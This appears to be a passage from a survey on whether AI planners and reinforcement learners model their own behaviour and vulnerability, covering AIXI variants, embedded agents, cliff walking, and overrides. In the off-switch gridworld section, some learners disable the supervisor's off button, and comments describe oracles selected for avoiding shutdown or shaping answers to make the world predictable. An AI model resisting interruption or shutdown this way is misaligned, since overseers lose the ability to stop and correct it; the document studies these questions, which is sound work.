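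However, Self-AIXI is mathematically defined as always taking the maximising action, so nothing can damage it within that definition. If the conditions for convergence hold, it must eventually do about as well as AIXI by AIXI's own standard. By that standard, the workshop is the better route. So Self-AIXI can learn to predict its own behaviour very well and still be as exposed to the anvil problem as AIXI.

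Self-AIXI can represent its own destruction in the same way as AIXI if its designers include environments that can stop producing percepts, which Catt and colleagues mention as one option. They also note that agents that meet certain stronger standards of optimality than AIXI does are certain to die. An agent that must learn to act optimally in every environment has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, and some of these may be deadly.

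### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter drop the assumption of independence. Their **joint AIXI** treats the whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence and considers every program that might be producing it. The robot's choices are then evidence about the world. If it notices that it is picking poor routes, it gives more weight to programs in which a flood has damaged its planner.

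In AIXI, probability can be lost where the environment fails to produce the next percept. In a joint sequence of actions and percepts, it can also be lost because the sequence ends where the next action should be. The second case is closer to what happens if the server floods while the campus carries on as usual.

But joint AIXI doesn't use these predictions about itself when it plans. It predicts each percept as if it had already taken the planned action, and it chooses its later actions with the same series of max operations as AIXI. Joint AIXI could be almost certain that the magnet will make it choose badly on Tuesday, or stop it from acting at all, and still value the workshop at 6.

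Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a very simple environment. Wyeth and Hutter consider one where the reward always equals the agent's action, which is either 0 or 1. They show that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the prediction that the next reward will match the action, even though every previous reward has. The probability it gives to the whole series of rewards falls towards zero, whereas AIXI's never falls below some fixed positive value, because one of the environments AIXI considers predicts every reward perfectly.

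These action sequences come from an imaginary adversary, and no computer program could produce them. Wyeth and Hutter study this worst case because joint AIXI's own behaviour is too complex to be among its hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about its actions. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

Normalisation partly repairs the failure by scaling up the probabilities at each step until they add up to 1. For example, 0.72 and 0.08 become 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised predictor learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with random events, but the question is open.

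Martin and colleagues interpret the probability that no percept will come as the agent's estimate of its chance of death, so normalisation also removes useful information. If scaling alone makes joint AIXI certain of the right reward, the missing probability must have been assigned to no percept coming, not to the wrong reward. On this interpretation, joint AIXI kept giving a substantial probability to its own death in an environment that couldn't kill it. Normalisation corrects this by making the chance of death zero everywhere, including in environments where the danger is real. A normalised joint AIXI could represent death only if its designers gave it an explicit percept for being dead.

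### When behaviour is evidence about the world

Meulemans and colleagues develop **embedded Bayesian agents**, which also predict their actions and percepts together. Such an agent considers different universes, each of which describes the behaviour of both the agent and everything around it. When it takes action a after history h, it updates its belief in universe λ:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

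Here w is its degree of belief, and ρ is the average prediction of all the universes, weighted by those beliefs.

For example, the robot might give a 90% probability to a universe in which the basement is dry and the robot picks a poor route 5% of the time. It gives the other 10% to a universe in which the basement is flooding and the robot picks a poor route half the time. It therefore expects to pick a poor route with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. If it then picks one, its probability that the basement is flooding rises to 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.095, or about 53%, whereas Self-AIXI would have left it at 10%.

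Meulemans and colleagues use this connection mainly to study how agents interact. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A prior that favours short programs can also incline the agent from the start to believe that others resemble it. Such a prior gives more weight to a universe with two similar agents than to one with two different agents, because the program can describe their shared features just once.

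This tendency might help a robot learn from the destruction of other robots that it is vulnerable too. But Meulemans and colleagues define similarity in terms of policies, which helps to predict what similar agents will choose. Agents with the same policy could still run on hardware that breaks in quite different circumstances.

Using actions as evidence can also lead to bad choices. If faulty robots call the technician much more often than healthy ones, calling is evidence of a fault. An agent that prefers the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken might therefore avoid calling, even though calling doesn't cause the fault. This is a familiar type of objection to evidential decision theory, which these agents follow. A common reply is that the robot usually knows its reasons for calling before it decides, so the call itself gives it no new evidence of a fault.

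How much the self-model affects an embedded agent's plans depends on how the agent plans. One version optimises all its future actions and ignores its self-model. Another optimises only its next k actions and uses its self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Suppose an agent's self-model correctly predicts that the agent will choose badly on Tuesday if it passes the magnet, and well if it doesn't. Without discounting, the agent values the routes as follows.

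| Actions it optimises | Workshop | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's only (k = 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 | Detour |
| Monday's and Tuesday's (k = 2) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0.8 + 5 = 5.8 | Workshop |

Both versions count the rewards from both days, so they have the same horizon. The version that plans less chooses better, because planning Tuesday's action means assuming that the agent will still be able to choose well on Tuesday. A long horizon therefore makes self-prediction important only if the agent doesn't plan distant steps as though it were certain to carry them out.

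The agent's predictions of itself and its surroundings become accurate if the true universe is among those it considers. Meulemans and colleagues construct classes of universes that include the true one, using either reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. But the true universe in this theorem combines an environment with an agent that always follows its planning rule. Once a magnet has corrupted the robot's planner, the robot no longer always follows that rule, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will predict its damaged behaviour.

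In the basic version of the theory, a universe is a probability distribution over endless histories. It can therefore represent the agent's death only as an endless series of uninformative percepts, during which the agent formally continues to act. The underlying mathematics also allows sequences that end, and a universe that included them could contain the agent's last action.

### How far the two abilities can separate

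| Agent | Does it predict its own behaviour? | Can it represent its destruction? | Can it represent its alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | Yes, as missing probability | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | Yes, if its environments can stop producing percepts | Only as a change in behaviour after something it observes |
| Joint AIXI | Yes, without a guarantee of accuracy | Yes, but after normalisation only with an explicit percept | Yes, but it ignores this when it plans |
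| Embedded, planning every step | Yes | Depends on the universes it considers | Yes, but it ignores this when it plans |
| Embedded, planning one step | Yes | Depends on the universes it considers | Yes, and its plans take account of it |

An agent can have either ability without the other. AIXI can estimate its chance of death without predicting any of its actions, while a normalised joint AIXI with no percept for death predicts its actions but can't represent its death. Improving one ability doesn't necessarily improve the other. For example, Self-AIXI could learn to predict its choices perfectly without changing its estimate of the danger in the loading bay.

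None of these agents has to know what kind of object it is. Even the embedded agents can store the connection between floods and poor routes as a correlation, without representing how water damages a server. Wyeth and Hutter discuss a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the computation that produces its universe. Overwriting those bits alters or destroys the agent, so the model includes physical vulnerability. But it assumes so little about the agent that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

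### The effect of unlimited computing power

No real computer could run any of these ideal agents. AIXI would have to weigh infinitely many programs, some of which never halt. Agents built with reflective oracles can be limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close a given guess is. These agents are therefore easier to approximate in principle, but still impractical.

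Unlimited computing power also removes much of the reason for an agent to study itself. AIXI never has to hurry, so it doesn't need to allow for the poor routes it would plan in two seconds. It has no use for a faster algorithm either, so Omohundro's argument that systems will study themselves in order to improve has little force for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle would treat recursive self-improvement, because its computing power is unlimited.

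Idealised agents are therefore more useful for refuting general claims than for predicting what real planners will learn. AIXI is a counterexample to the claim that excellent planning always requires a model of one's own behaviour, but this doesn't show that a robot with limited memory could do without one. The most efficient way for such a robot to predict its own mistakes might even be to use a few facts about its hardware, such as that heat slows its processor. Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ones they analyse.

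Catt and colleagues tested computable approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation, which predicts its own actions, did better in three and equally well in the other two. This is some evidence that self-prediction helps when computing power is limited.

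## Can a planner infer that it can be destroyed?

Joint AIXI and the embedded agents can predict their own behaviour without knowing what kind of object they are, but a planner might still be able to work this out. People have to learn, through observation, experiment and teaching, that they think with their brains. Most of the arguments about whether an artificial planner could do the same are thought experiments about AIXI. AIXI is a difficult test case because, in Wyeth and Hutter's description, it assumes that nothing in the environment overwrites its policy.

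### The agent finds its own computer

Suppose the delivery robot's planning software runs on a laptop in an unlocked office, and nobody has told the robot this. It delivers a parcel there and starts to experiment.

1. It changes a bit in the laptop's memory, and its camera image turns blue.
2. It tampers with other objects in the office, and none of them has this effect.
3. It finds another bit in the laptop that carries its reward.
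4. It concludes that what it sees and the reward it gets both depend on this laptop.
5. It already knows that heavy objects crush laptops, so it keeps them away from this one.

The robot doesn't need a concept of itself for any of these steps. It protects the laptop as it would protect anything else its reward depends on.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that this kind of discovery would be incomplete. In the essay's dialogue, Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, suggests a scanner that reports the state of every transistor in AIXI's computer, so that AIXI can learn exactly how its hardware works. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings perfectly and still assume that its future actions will result from its present memories. The readings are just more percepts, and AIXI's formula still supplies the future actions from outside the model.

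The robot's experiments have the same gap. They show that the laptop affects what the robot sees, but not that the laptop chooses the robot's actions. If the robot studies the circuits in detail, it may want to keep those that carry commands to its wheels or deliver images and rewards. But the circuits that compute the commands may look useless, because in the robot's model the commands come from elsewhere. Those circuits also use power, produce heat and might short-circuit the important parts. So the robot might remove the processor, even though it wouldn't drop an anvil on the laptop.

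One reply is that no program can in general know its own output before computing it, so every real agent has to treat part of itself as a black box and should leave that part alone. But the robot would have to know which part that is. A robot with only a rough idea of how the laptop works would protect the whole machine, so knowing more about the laptop's hardware could make the robot less safe.

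A comment under *The Problem with AIXI* describes a better experiment. AIXI finds a large computer, called BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. At a harmless moment, it alters BRAIN slightly so that their outputs differ, and discovers that the world responds to BRAIN's. Bensinger accepts that this could happen but thinks AIXI would still regard BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel. The commenter answers that AIXI would be careful with the tool anyway, because without it AIXI's outputs would no longer affect its inputs. That gives AIXI a good reason not to crush BRAIN, but no reason to expect that altering BRAIN could make its own choices worse.

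### When something overrides the agent's actions

The BRAIN experiment works only if AIXI can notice that BRAIN did something AIXI hadn't chosen. The usual definition of AIXI specifies its behaviour only for histories in which it made every choice itself. Suppose it chooses to turn left, but an engineer holds a magnet near the laptop and the robot turns right. The simplest way to extend the definition is to record the action as "right" and have AIXI choose the best next action. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend and learns nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes. It sees nothing strange in the robot turning right, because the recorded action was "right".

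One proposed patch changes the recorded actions. At every step, the patched agent recalculates what AIXI would have chosen from the beginning, given the percepts it received:

a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

It then plans as if it had taken these actions. Its history now contains the action "left" followed by a view of the robot turning right, and it has to explain the mismatch. If mismatches happen exactly when a magnet is near the laptop, it gives more weight to environments in which magnets interfere with its commands. It can extrapolate from weak magnets to strong ones, and perhaps to an anvil that would stop its commands from ever having any effect.

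The patch would change AIXI's decision about the workshop in the previous section, where a magnet would make the robot take a worthless route on Tuesday. Unpatched AIXI values the workshop at 6 and the detour at 5.8, so it chooses the workshop. A patched AIXI that has learned about magnets expects something to override its choice on Tuesday, so it values the workshop at 1 and takes the detour.

The patch also provably deals with interference as well as possible. If some process alters the patched agent's actions, the agent can expect the same total reward as an ordinary AIXI with unaltered actions and an environment that includes that process.

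However, the patched agent still doesn't believe that a laptop produces its choices, only that magnets can keep its wheels from following them. It needs engineers to tamper gently with its computer before it meets a serious danger, and it might learn nothing from the mere fact that computers exist. The patch also assumes that the agent recalculates its past choices correctly. On a real robot, the damaged laptop would do the recalculating, so the robot might detect the interference only once the magnet was gone, and might never detect permanent damage.

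### An agent spread over several machines

Another comment under *The Problem with AIXI* imagines an agent that runs on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. Whenever one is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. If each of four machines provides a quarter of its reward, the agent can extrapolate that losing all four would leave it with no reward, without ever having experienced its own destruction.

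Someone replied that the agent would see New York go dark but could not tell the machine there from an ally that had been helping it. The original commenter answered that an ally that always tells the truth and carries out every request deserves the same protection. That seems right, and it is enough to make the agent protect its machines.

But the agent has learned only that it can lose sensors and actuators. After each loss, it kept choosing actions for the remaining machines, which might even suggest that its choosing doesn't depend on any machine. It would have better evidence that it can be destroyed if the machines also shared the work of planning. Each loss would then make its planning slower or its plans worse, and it could extrapolate to a point where it couldn't plan at all.

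### Pain and punishment

Engineers could also teach an agent to avoid danger without teaching it about death. Xia suggests reducing AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift an anvil over its head, and rewarding it for moving away from a volcano. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after learning to avoid eight such dangers it should recognise a ninth. Bensinger gives three reasons to doubt this.

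- AIXI learns what its supervisors consider dangerous. If it predicts that they will overlook an unusual danger, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid it.
- A small punishment may not outweigh curiosity. Suppose jumping off a cliff costs 2 points and AIXI sees a 5% chance of a reward of 50 at the bottom. It expects to gain 0.5 by jumping. To be safe, the punishment might have to be about as large as everything AIXI could earn up to its horizon.
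- AIXI may notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button. When its supervisors leave, it has a reason to find out what happens at the edge of the cliff.

Pain sensors in the robot's body would solve the last problem, since they work when nobody is watching. But they are useful only if the pain starts before the damage becomes fatal. Bensinger's example is a robot that rescues climbers. It has to work at the edge of a cliff, so its engineers can't simply punish it for going there, and one wrong step could destroy it.

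Pain is important for humans too. People who can't feel it may blind themselves by poking their eyes, or walk on an injured foot until they lose the leg, even though they know they have bodies.

### Learning from other machines

A robot controlled by AIXI might see a machine just like it get crushed and stop moving. Bensinger says he can learn from other people's deaths and brain injuries because he thinks of himself as one mind among many. AIXI doesn't think of itself that way, so the destruction of its twin is just another image from its camera, and its own percepts continue.

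AIXI also can't fully simulate its twin. The same is true of AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. If l is 20 and t is 1,000, it has to run about a million programs for up to 1,000 steps each, or roughly a billion steps per decision. None of those programs has enough time to simulate another AIXItl. But a rough model might be enough, since, as Xia points out, a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one.

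A commenter suggests putting several AIXItl agents in a room with mirrors and letting each read the others' observations and rewards. After some years, each agent's simplest explanation of the data might be that the same kind of process produces every agent's experience, including its own. If an anvil then hits one agent and its data turns to garbage, the others have a reason to avoid anvils. This is more informative than watching a twin break, because the survivors also learn what happened to its inputs. Agents could plausibly learn this way that they are physically vulnerable, but nobody has shown that AIXItl would find the explanation this requires.

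It would be quicker to tell the robot, "This laptop is you." Children, after all, have to learn from somebody that they think with their brains. Bensinger objects that AIXI can consider every way the world could be, but not every way it could be located in that world, so it can't connect "you" to anything in its model. The engineers could instead tell it that its reward will drop to zero forever if the laptop breaks. AIXI can represent this claim, and it has some reason to believe it if the engineers have been right about 200 other things. It would then protect the laptop without learning that it thinks with the laptop.

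### No evidence from one's own end

No agent can learn from its own destruction, so its expectations depend heavily on which theory it considers simpler. Bensinger argues that for AIXI, the simpler theory is always that its percepts will continue, because a program that stops needs an extra rule that AIXI has never seen in use. If that rule takes 20 bits, the program without it starts with about a million times as much weight. He compares this to a morning of strange accidents with a toaster. However many times you burned yourself, you wouldn't conclude that trying to make toast again would end the universe.

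A commenter who works as a Bayesian statistician has the opposite intuition. Once an agent knows that anvils crush computers in general, a theory in which its own percepts survive the anvil must make an exception for its own computer. If specifying that exception takes 20 bits, the theory that the anvil ends its percepts is favored by about a million to one.

The disagreement depends partly on how the agent connects its percepts to the physical world. If it theorizes that its percepts are the voltages in the laptop's memory, then there are no percepts once the memory is gone. If it theorizes that they are the electric fields at certain points in space, those fields still exist after the anvil falls, so the agent might expect to keep perceiving something, perhaps noise. Before the anvil falls, both theories could fit the data equally well. Neither Bensinger nor the commenter calculates which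 kind of theory is shorter, so the argument about simplicity is unresolved.

### Avoiding damage without understanding it

A forecast of the robot's behaviour can contain everything a planner needs without including the cause, just as a single number for the risk was enough in the loading bay. Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, Alexei, is an extreme case, because his only reason for seeking information is to find out which game he is playing.

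The explanation becomes important when the robot meets a new danger that doesn't hurt. Suppose the robot's fastest route passes a new physics laboratory that emits radiation, which can corrupt computer memory but doesn't set off any of the robot's pain sensors. A robot that has learned from pain to avoid collisions, heat and water has no reason to avoid this route, and may use it for weeks while errors build up in its memory. But if it knows that its choices depend on computer memory, it can read the warning sign and go another way. Similarly, people can't smell carbon monoxide, but they buy detectors because they know what it does to the body.

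The two robots also differ when something painful is good for them. If a technician opens the casing to replace a failing memory chip, the first robot's damage sensors go off and it drives away, while the second holds still. If the planning software runs on a server in the basement and a pipe bursts there, the second robot might drive into the water to close the valve, ruining its body to save its planner.

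However, these cases don't provide a perfect test. With enough training to obey warning signs and cooperate with technicians, the first robot might make the same choices as the second in every situation anyone thought to test. The two robots would then differ only in situations nobody had anticipated, which is also where Bensinger expects training by punishment to fail.

### Can a capable planner stay ignorant of its hardware?

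Engineers might want to keep a planner ignorant of its hardware, if that is possible. Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposed this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would learn to predict text or video from the internet, but its world model would contain no "me". It might read about an AI project that uses a supercomputer in Mexico, while running on that supercomputer, and not conclude that it was the AI in the project. Byrnes expected that such a system would not protect itself or manipulate people, because it wouldn't know that it was a physical computation with effects on the world.

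In the comments, a critic doubted that anybody knew how to build one. A system that knows it affects the world can predict the world more easily, so training it to predict accurately might produce this knowledge whether or not its designers want it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) describes a related incentive. If people judge an oracle by the accuracy of its predictions, it can do better by giving answers that make the world more predictable. To do this deliberately, the oracle would need to know that its answers have effects, but it wouldn't need to know anything about its hardware.

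Removing every clue from the data would also be hard. One commenter had worked for an advertising company that removed personal details from its records. The records met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow each one down to about three people on average. Byrnes preferred to leave the data alone and keep information about the system's own workings out of its world model. He hoped engineers could verify this separation formally, but he didn't have a design. He soon replaced the proposal with a revised one, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, and later added a note that he was no longer excited about that direction either.

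The proposal was not meant for planners. According to Byrnes, an ordinary agent trained by rewards is already self-aware in his sense, because its model has a special place for its own actions. In a footnote, he says that a self-unaware agent would immediately start to model itself. That self-model needn't include the agent's hardware, since AIXI's formula also has a special place for its actions, yet AIXI does not model the hardware it runs on.

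But a planner's knowledge of its own actions makes it easier to find its hardware. Suppose a planner thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the supercomputer in Mexico is connected to it. It then reads the supercomputer's last 20 yes-or-no decisions, and they all match its own. An unrelated machine would match all 20 by chance about one time in a million, so the planner should now consider a connection about as likely as not. Ten more matches would raise the odds to about a thousand to one in favor of a connection.

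The planner could still conclude that it controls the supercomputer from somewhere else. A power cut would help it decide which is true. If the supercomputer is off for an hour and the planner runs elsewhere, the planner should experience an hour in which its commands have no effect. If it runs on the supercomputer, that hour will be missing from its experience. A planner that assumes its continuity might conclude that the world had jumped forward by an hour, but it would have to explain why this happens only when that machine loses power. So a capable planner with access to news and a clock would probably soon learn what hardware it runs on, unless its design prevented it from considering the right explanation.

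A planner might take longer to learn that it can be destroyed if it could do well without knowing this. Another commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* pointed out that selection can favour self-preservation without awareness. Oracles whose answers happen to make people less likely to shut them down will last longer, and engineers may copy them.

Bensinger thinks AIXI itself would learn not to build machines that, like it, don't know they can be destroyed. If it built computable AIs to work in its environment, it could observe what happened to them, and it would soon stop building that kind.

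## Simulated learners that account for their own mistakes and interruptions

Anyone can run a small learner in a simulated world and read every number it has stored, whereas nobody can run AIXI to settle disagreements about what it would conclude. The simplest learners below store one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total reward that will follow if the learner takes that action. They are not full planners, because they look up these estimates instead of working through possible futures. But the total reward over many steps depends on what the learner does later, so each learning rule has to assume something about the learner's future behaviour.

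### A walk beside a cliff

Cliff walking is a standard textbook example in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. A walker moves up, down, left or right on a grid four squares high and twelve wide. It starts in the bottom left corner, its goal is in the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the walker back to the start. The episode ends when the walker reaches the goal.

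The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A path one row higher takes 15, and a path along the top row takes 17. A walker that never made a mistake should take the edge path.

This walker does make mistakes, because it has to try out actions to learn. In the textbook version, it moves in a random direction 10% of the time. A quarter of those moves go down, so on each of the ten edge squares it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. If we ignore slips in other directions, it gets past all ten squares 78% of the time. On average, it falls about 0.29 times before it reaches the goal and loses about 29 points as a result. It would lose only 2 points by walking one row higher. With these rewards, the edge is the better path only if the walker moves at random less than about 0.8% of the time.

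### Two rules for valuing the next step

Suppose the walker takes action A in state S, receives reward R and arrives in state S′. **Sarsa** then waits until the walker has picked its next action, A′, and updates its table:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

**Q-learning** uses the best next action in the table, whatever the walker picks:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

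Here α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. In cliff walking γ is 1, so later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

For example, the walker might step right onto an edge square eight steps from the goal. The best action there is worth −8. Stepping off the cliff from there is worth −113, the penalty of 100 plus the 13 steps from the start to the goal. Q-learning moves its estimate for the step right towards −1 − 8 = −9 every time. Sarsa usually does the same, but one time in forty the walker's next move is down, and Sarsa then moves its estimate towards −1 − 113 = −114. If no other slip lowered the return, Sarsa's estimate would settle at about −11.6. Slips lower Sarsa's estimates for every edge square in this way, and the losses add up along the path, so Sarsa learns to walk through the upper part of the grid, while Q-learning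 learns to walk along the edge.

While they are still making random moves, Sarsa earns roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning roughly −50. Q-learning earns less because it has correctly learned the best path for a walker that never makes random moves, but it still makes them itself. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports the same two paths for walkers that make random moves 30% of the time, and explains that the path along the edge is optimal only if later actions are optimal too.

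Both learners have the same horizon, so a long horizon alone doesn't make a learner allow for its own slips. A long horizon is still necessary, because if γ were 0, the two rules would be identical and a step along the edge would be worth −1, like a step anywhere else.

Sarsa's caution also depends on how much the walker explores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Sarsa learns the value of the exploring policy, and reaches the optimal values only if exploration gradually fades while the walker still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

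### Is there a self-model in the table?

Sarsa averages over what happened, including its slips, but it doesn't store its slip rate. Nothing in its table shows whether the agent slips because it is clumsy or because the path is crumbling.

This matters if the engineers switch off the walker's random moves. A planner that stored its slip rate as a separate number could set it to zero and walk along the edge on its next trip. Sarsa's table would still contain the low values it learned for the edge squares when the walker made random moves. Since the walker no longer strays from its usual path, it doesn't visit those squares and update their values, so it may take the detour forever.

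A variant called Expected Sarsa comes closer to having a self-model. It replaces the single next action with an average over all of them, weighted by how likely the walker is to take each one:

Σₐ π(a | S′) Q(S′, a)

To compute this average, the walker has to consult its own policy, π, about a state in which it has not yet acted. By Minsky's definition, the policy is therefore a small model of the walker's future behaviour. If the policy always picks the best action, the average equals the maximum and Expected Sarsa becomes Q-learning.

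You can't tell from the path alone which kind of learner took it. In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), a method called G-learning avoided the cliff even better than Expected Sarsa, although it doesn't learn the value of its exploring behaviour. Its updates assume a different policy, which happens to favour paths far from the cliff early in learning.

### When something else changes the action

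The walker's slips come from its own policy. A supervisor or a fault can also replace an action after the policy has chosen it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study what different learners make of this. They add one function to the usual mathematical description of an environment:

P_A(a | π, s)

The function gives the probability that the agent actually performs action a in state s, given its policy π. It can describe a supervisor's override, a worn motor or physical damage to the agent.

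The experiments compare four learners. Q-learning works as before. Sarsa has two versions: **Virtual Sarsa** uses a next action drawn from the policy, while **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action the agent performs. The fourth learner, an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES, tries out whole policies and uses only the total reward of each.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if nothing ever changed their actions. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for changes to its later actions but not to its current one. A learner that maximises total reward accounts for both. The proofs for the first three learners assume that the agent performs every action in every state infinitely often.

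Virtual Sarsa's updates use its own policy, including the random moves, so it would avoid the cliff for as long as it explored. But the updates use only the actions it picks, so they can't account for a supervisor who makes it do something else.

Empirical Sarsa does poorly on a three-armed slot machine that inverts the agent's preferences, so that the agent is least likely to pull the arm it favours most. The arms pay 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa favoured the first arm completely and earned −0.46 on average. Each game lasts one step, so there is no later action for Empirical Sarsa to allow for. The evolution strategy learned to give the worst arm a probability of 65% and the best arm 2%, and it earned 0.55. REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts the policy directly, behaved differently from all the others and earned −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account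 of its behaviour to future work.

### Whisky and the off switch

Langlois and Everitt also tested the learners on two small worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). They made some changes so that the worlds were easier to learn. In the first, a bottle of whisky stands between the agent and its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are replaced with random ones that tend to lead away from the goal. After drinking, an agent that always tries to move right moves right 19% of the time and left 36% of the time.

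Q-learning makes the same error with the whisky that AIXI made with the magnet in the workshop. It calculates values as if the agent will take the best action at every later step, so it counts the reward for the whisky but not the reward lost through later mistakes.

In the second world, the agent has to pass through a cell where a supervisor stops it half the time. A stopped agent stays there until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but that makes its route longer. It loses a point per step and earns 50 points for reaching the goal. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route by the button takes 14. The direct route then earns 40 if the supervisor doesn't stop the agent and −100 if they do, for an average of −30, while the route by the button always earns 36. Q-learning compares 40 with 36, so it chooses the direct route.

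| Learner | What it assumes about its next action | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | It will perform the best one | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | It will perform what its policy picks | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | It will act as it has acted so far | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, since it only compares total rewards | Yes | No |

These are the results after at least ten million training steps. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth in the off-switch world, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training.

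Virtual Sarsa evaluates the policy it is following and still ignores the overrides. This disproves Leike and colleagues' earlier view that learners differ in this respect because some, such as Sarsa, evaluate the policy they are following and others, such as Q-learning, evaluate a different one.

Whether a learner accounts for its own impairment also depends on which action the engineers record. If they record the action the agent chose in the whisky world instead of the one it performed, the effects of drunkenness become part of how the world responds to its choices, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The proposed patch for AIXI relied on the same change.

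This applies to planners too. Value iteration, a standard way to compute a plan from a known model of the environment, solves the same equation as Q-learning. If the model perfectly describes what each performed action does, a planner using value iteration will also drink the whisky, however far ahead it plans.

Engineers may want a learner to ignore overrides. Laurent Orseau and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it learns a policy that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Q-learning meets this definition if it explores enough. But a learner that can't recognize its off switch as a problem can't recognize damage as a problem either, and Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning won't detect and avoid harm to itself.

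### Overrides in larger learners

More recent work replaces the tables with neural networks. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone that flies to a destination through moving traffic. The drone often lacks current information about the other aircraft, so its network keeps a running memory of what it has observed. Sometimes a supervisor temporarily takes over the steering. The memory keeps updating during the takeover, but with observations that result from the supervisor's manoeuvres.

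When the drone regains control, its memory contains less usable information about the task, and it is more likely to crash. The error can also grow, because the disrupted memory leads to different actions, which change the flight path and further alter the memory. Conrad and colleagues built three networks that process information about the interruption separately. The best one had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the ordinary network and did no worse on uninterrupted flights.

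This is good evidence for the value claim, because the drone flies better when it can account for somebody else having steered. It is weak evidence for the selection claim, because the ordinary network had not learned to cope with interruptions by itself, and its engineers chose the design that led to the improvement.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies learners whose only signal is a reward of −1 for each emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one simulation, a supervisor stops a landing craft if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner that tried only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. Some actions never directly cause a stop but lead to states where one is unavoidable, so a learner needs a long enough horizon to rule them out. It doesn't need to know what a stop does to it, and it would act the same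 way if the −1 were for a fine.

It is harder to tell why a language model ignores its off switch. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models text versions of these worlds without explaining the symbols or the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, walked into the interruption cell and seemed as indifferent to interruption as Q-learning. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the letter I for an item to collect. When the supervisor stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". All four models scored close to the maximum in the whisky world, but these scores don't show whether they foresaw how the whisky would affect their actions.

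### Learners with many lives

Sarsa learns about the cliff by falling off it. After each fall, the walker returns to the start and keeps its table of learned values, which now reflects the −100 penalty. A Q-learner walking along the edge falls about 150 times in 500 episodes. Leike and colleagues also reset their worlds at the start of each episode, so an agent that a supervisor stopped "until the end" of one episode can act again in the next.

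The proofs also apply only to an agent that can survive every action and try it again, as does the theorem of Richens and colleagues. They therefore wouldn't cover a walker that died when it fell off the cliff.

Suppose the fall destroyed the walker before it could update its table, and every entry started at zero. The walker loses a point for each ordinary step, so the actions it has tried soon have negative values, while the fatal step stays at zero because no walker returns to correct it. With either Sarsa or Q-learning, a walker on an edge square would then step off as soon as it had tried the other directions. Martin and colleagues found the same problem in AIXI when all its rewards are negative. If every entry started at −1,000 instead, the walker would avoid the cliff, but also everything else it hadn't tried. Either way, the starting values would determine whether it steps off, because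 it has learned nothing about the fall.

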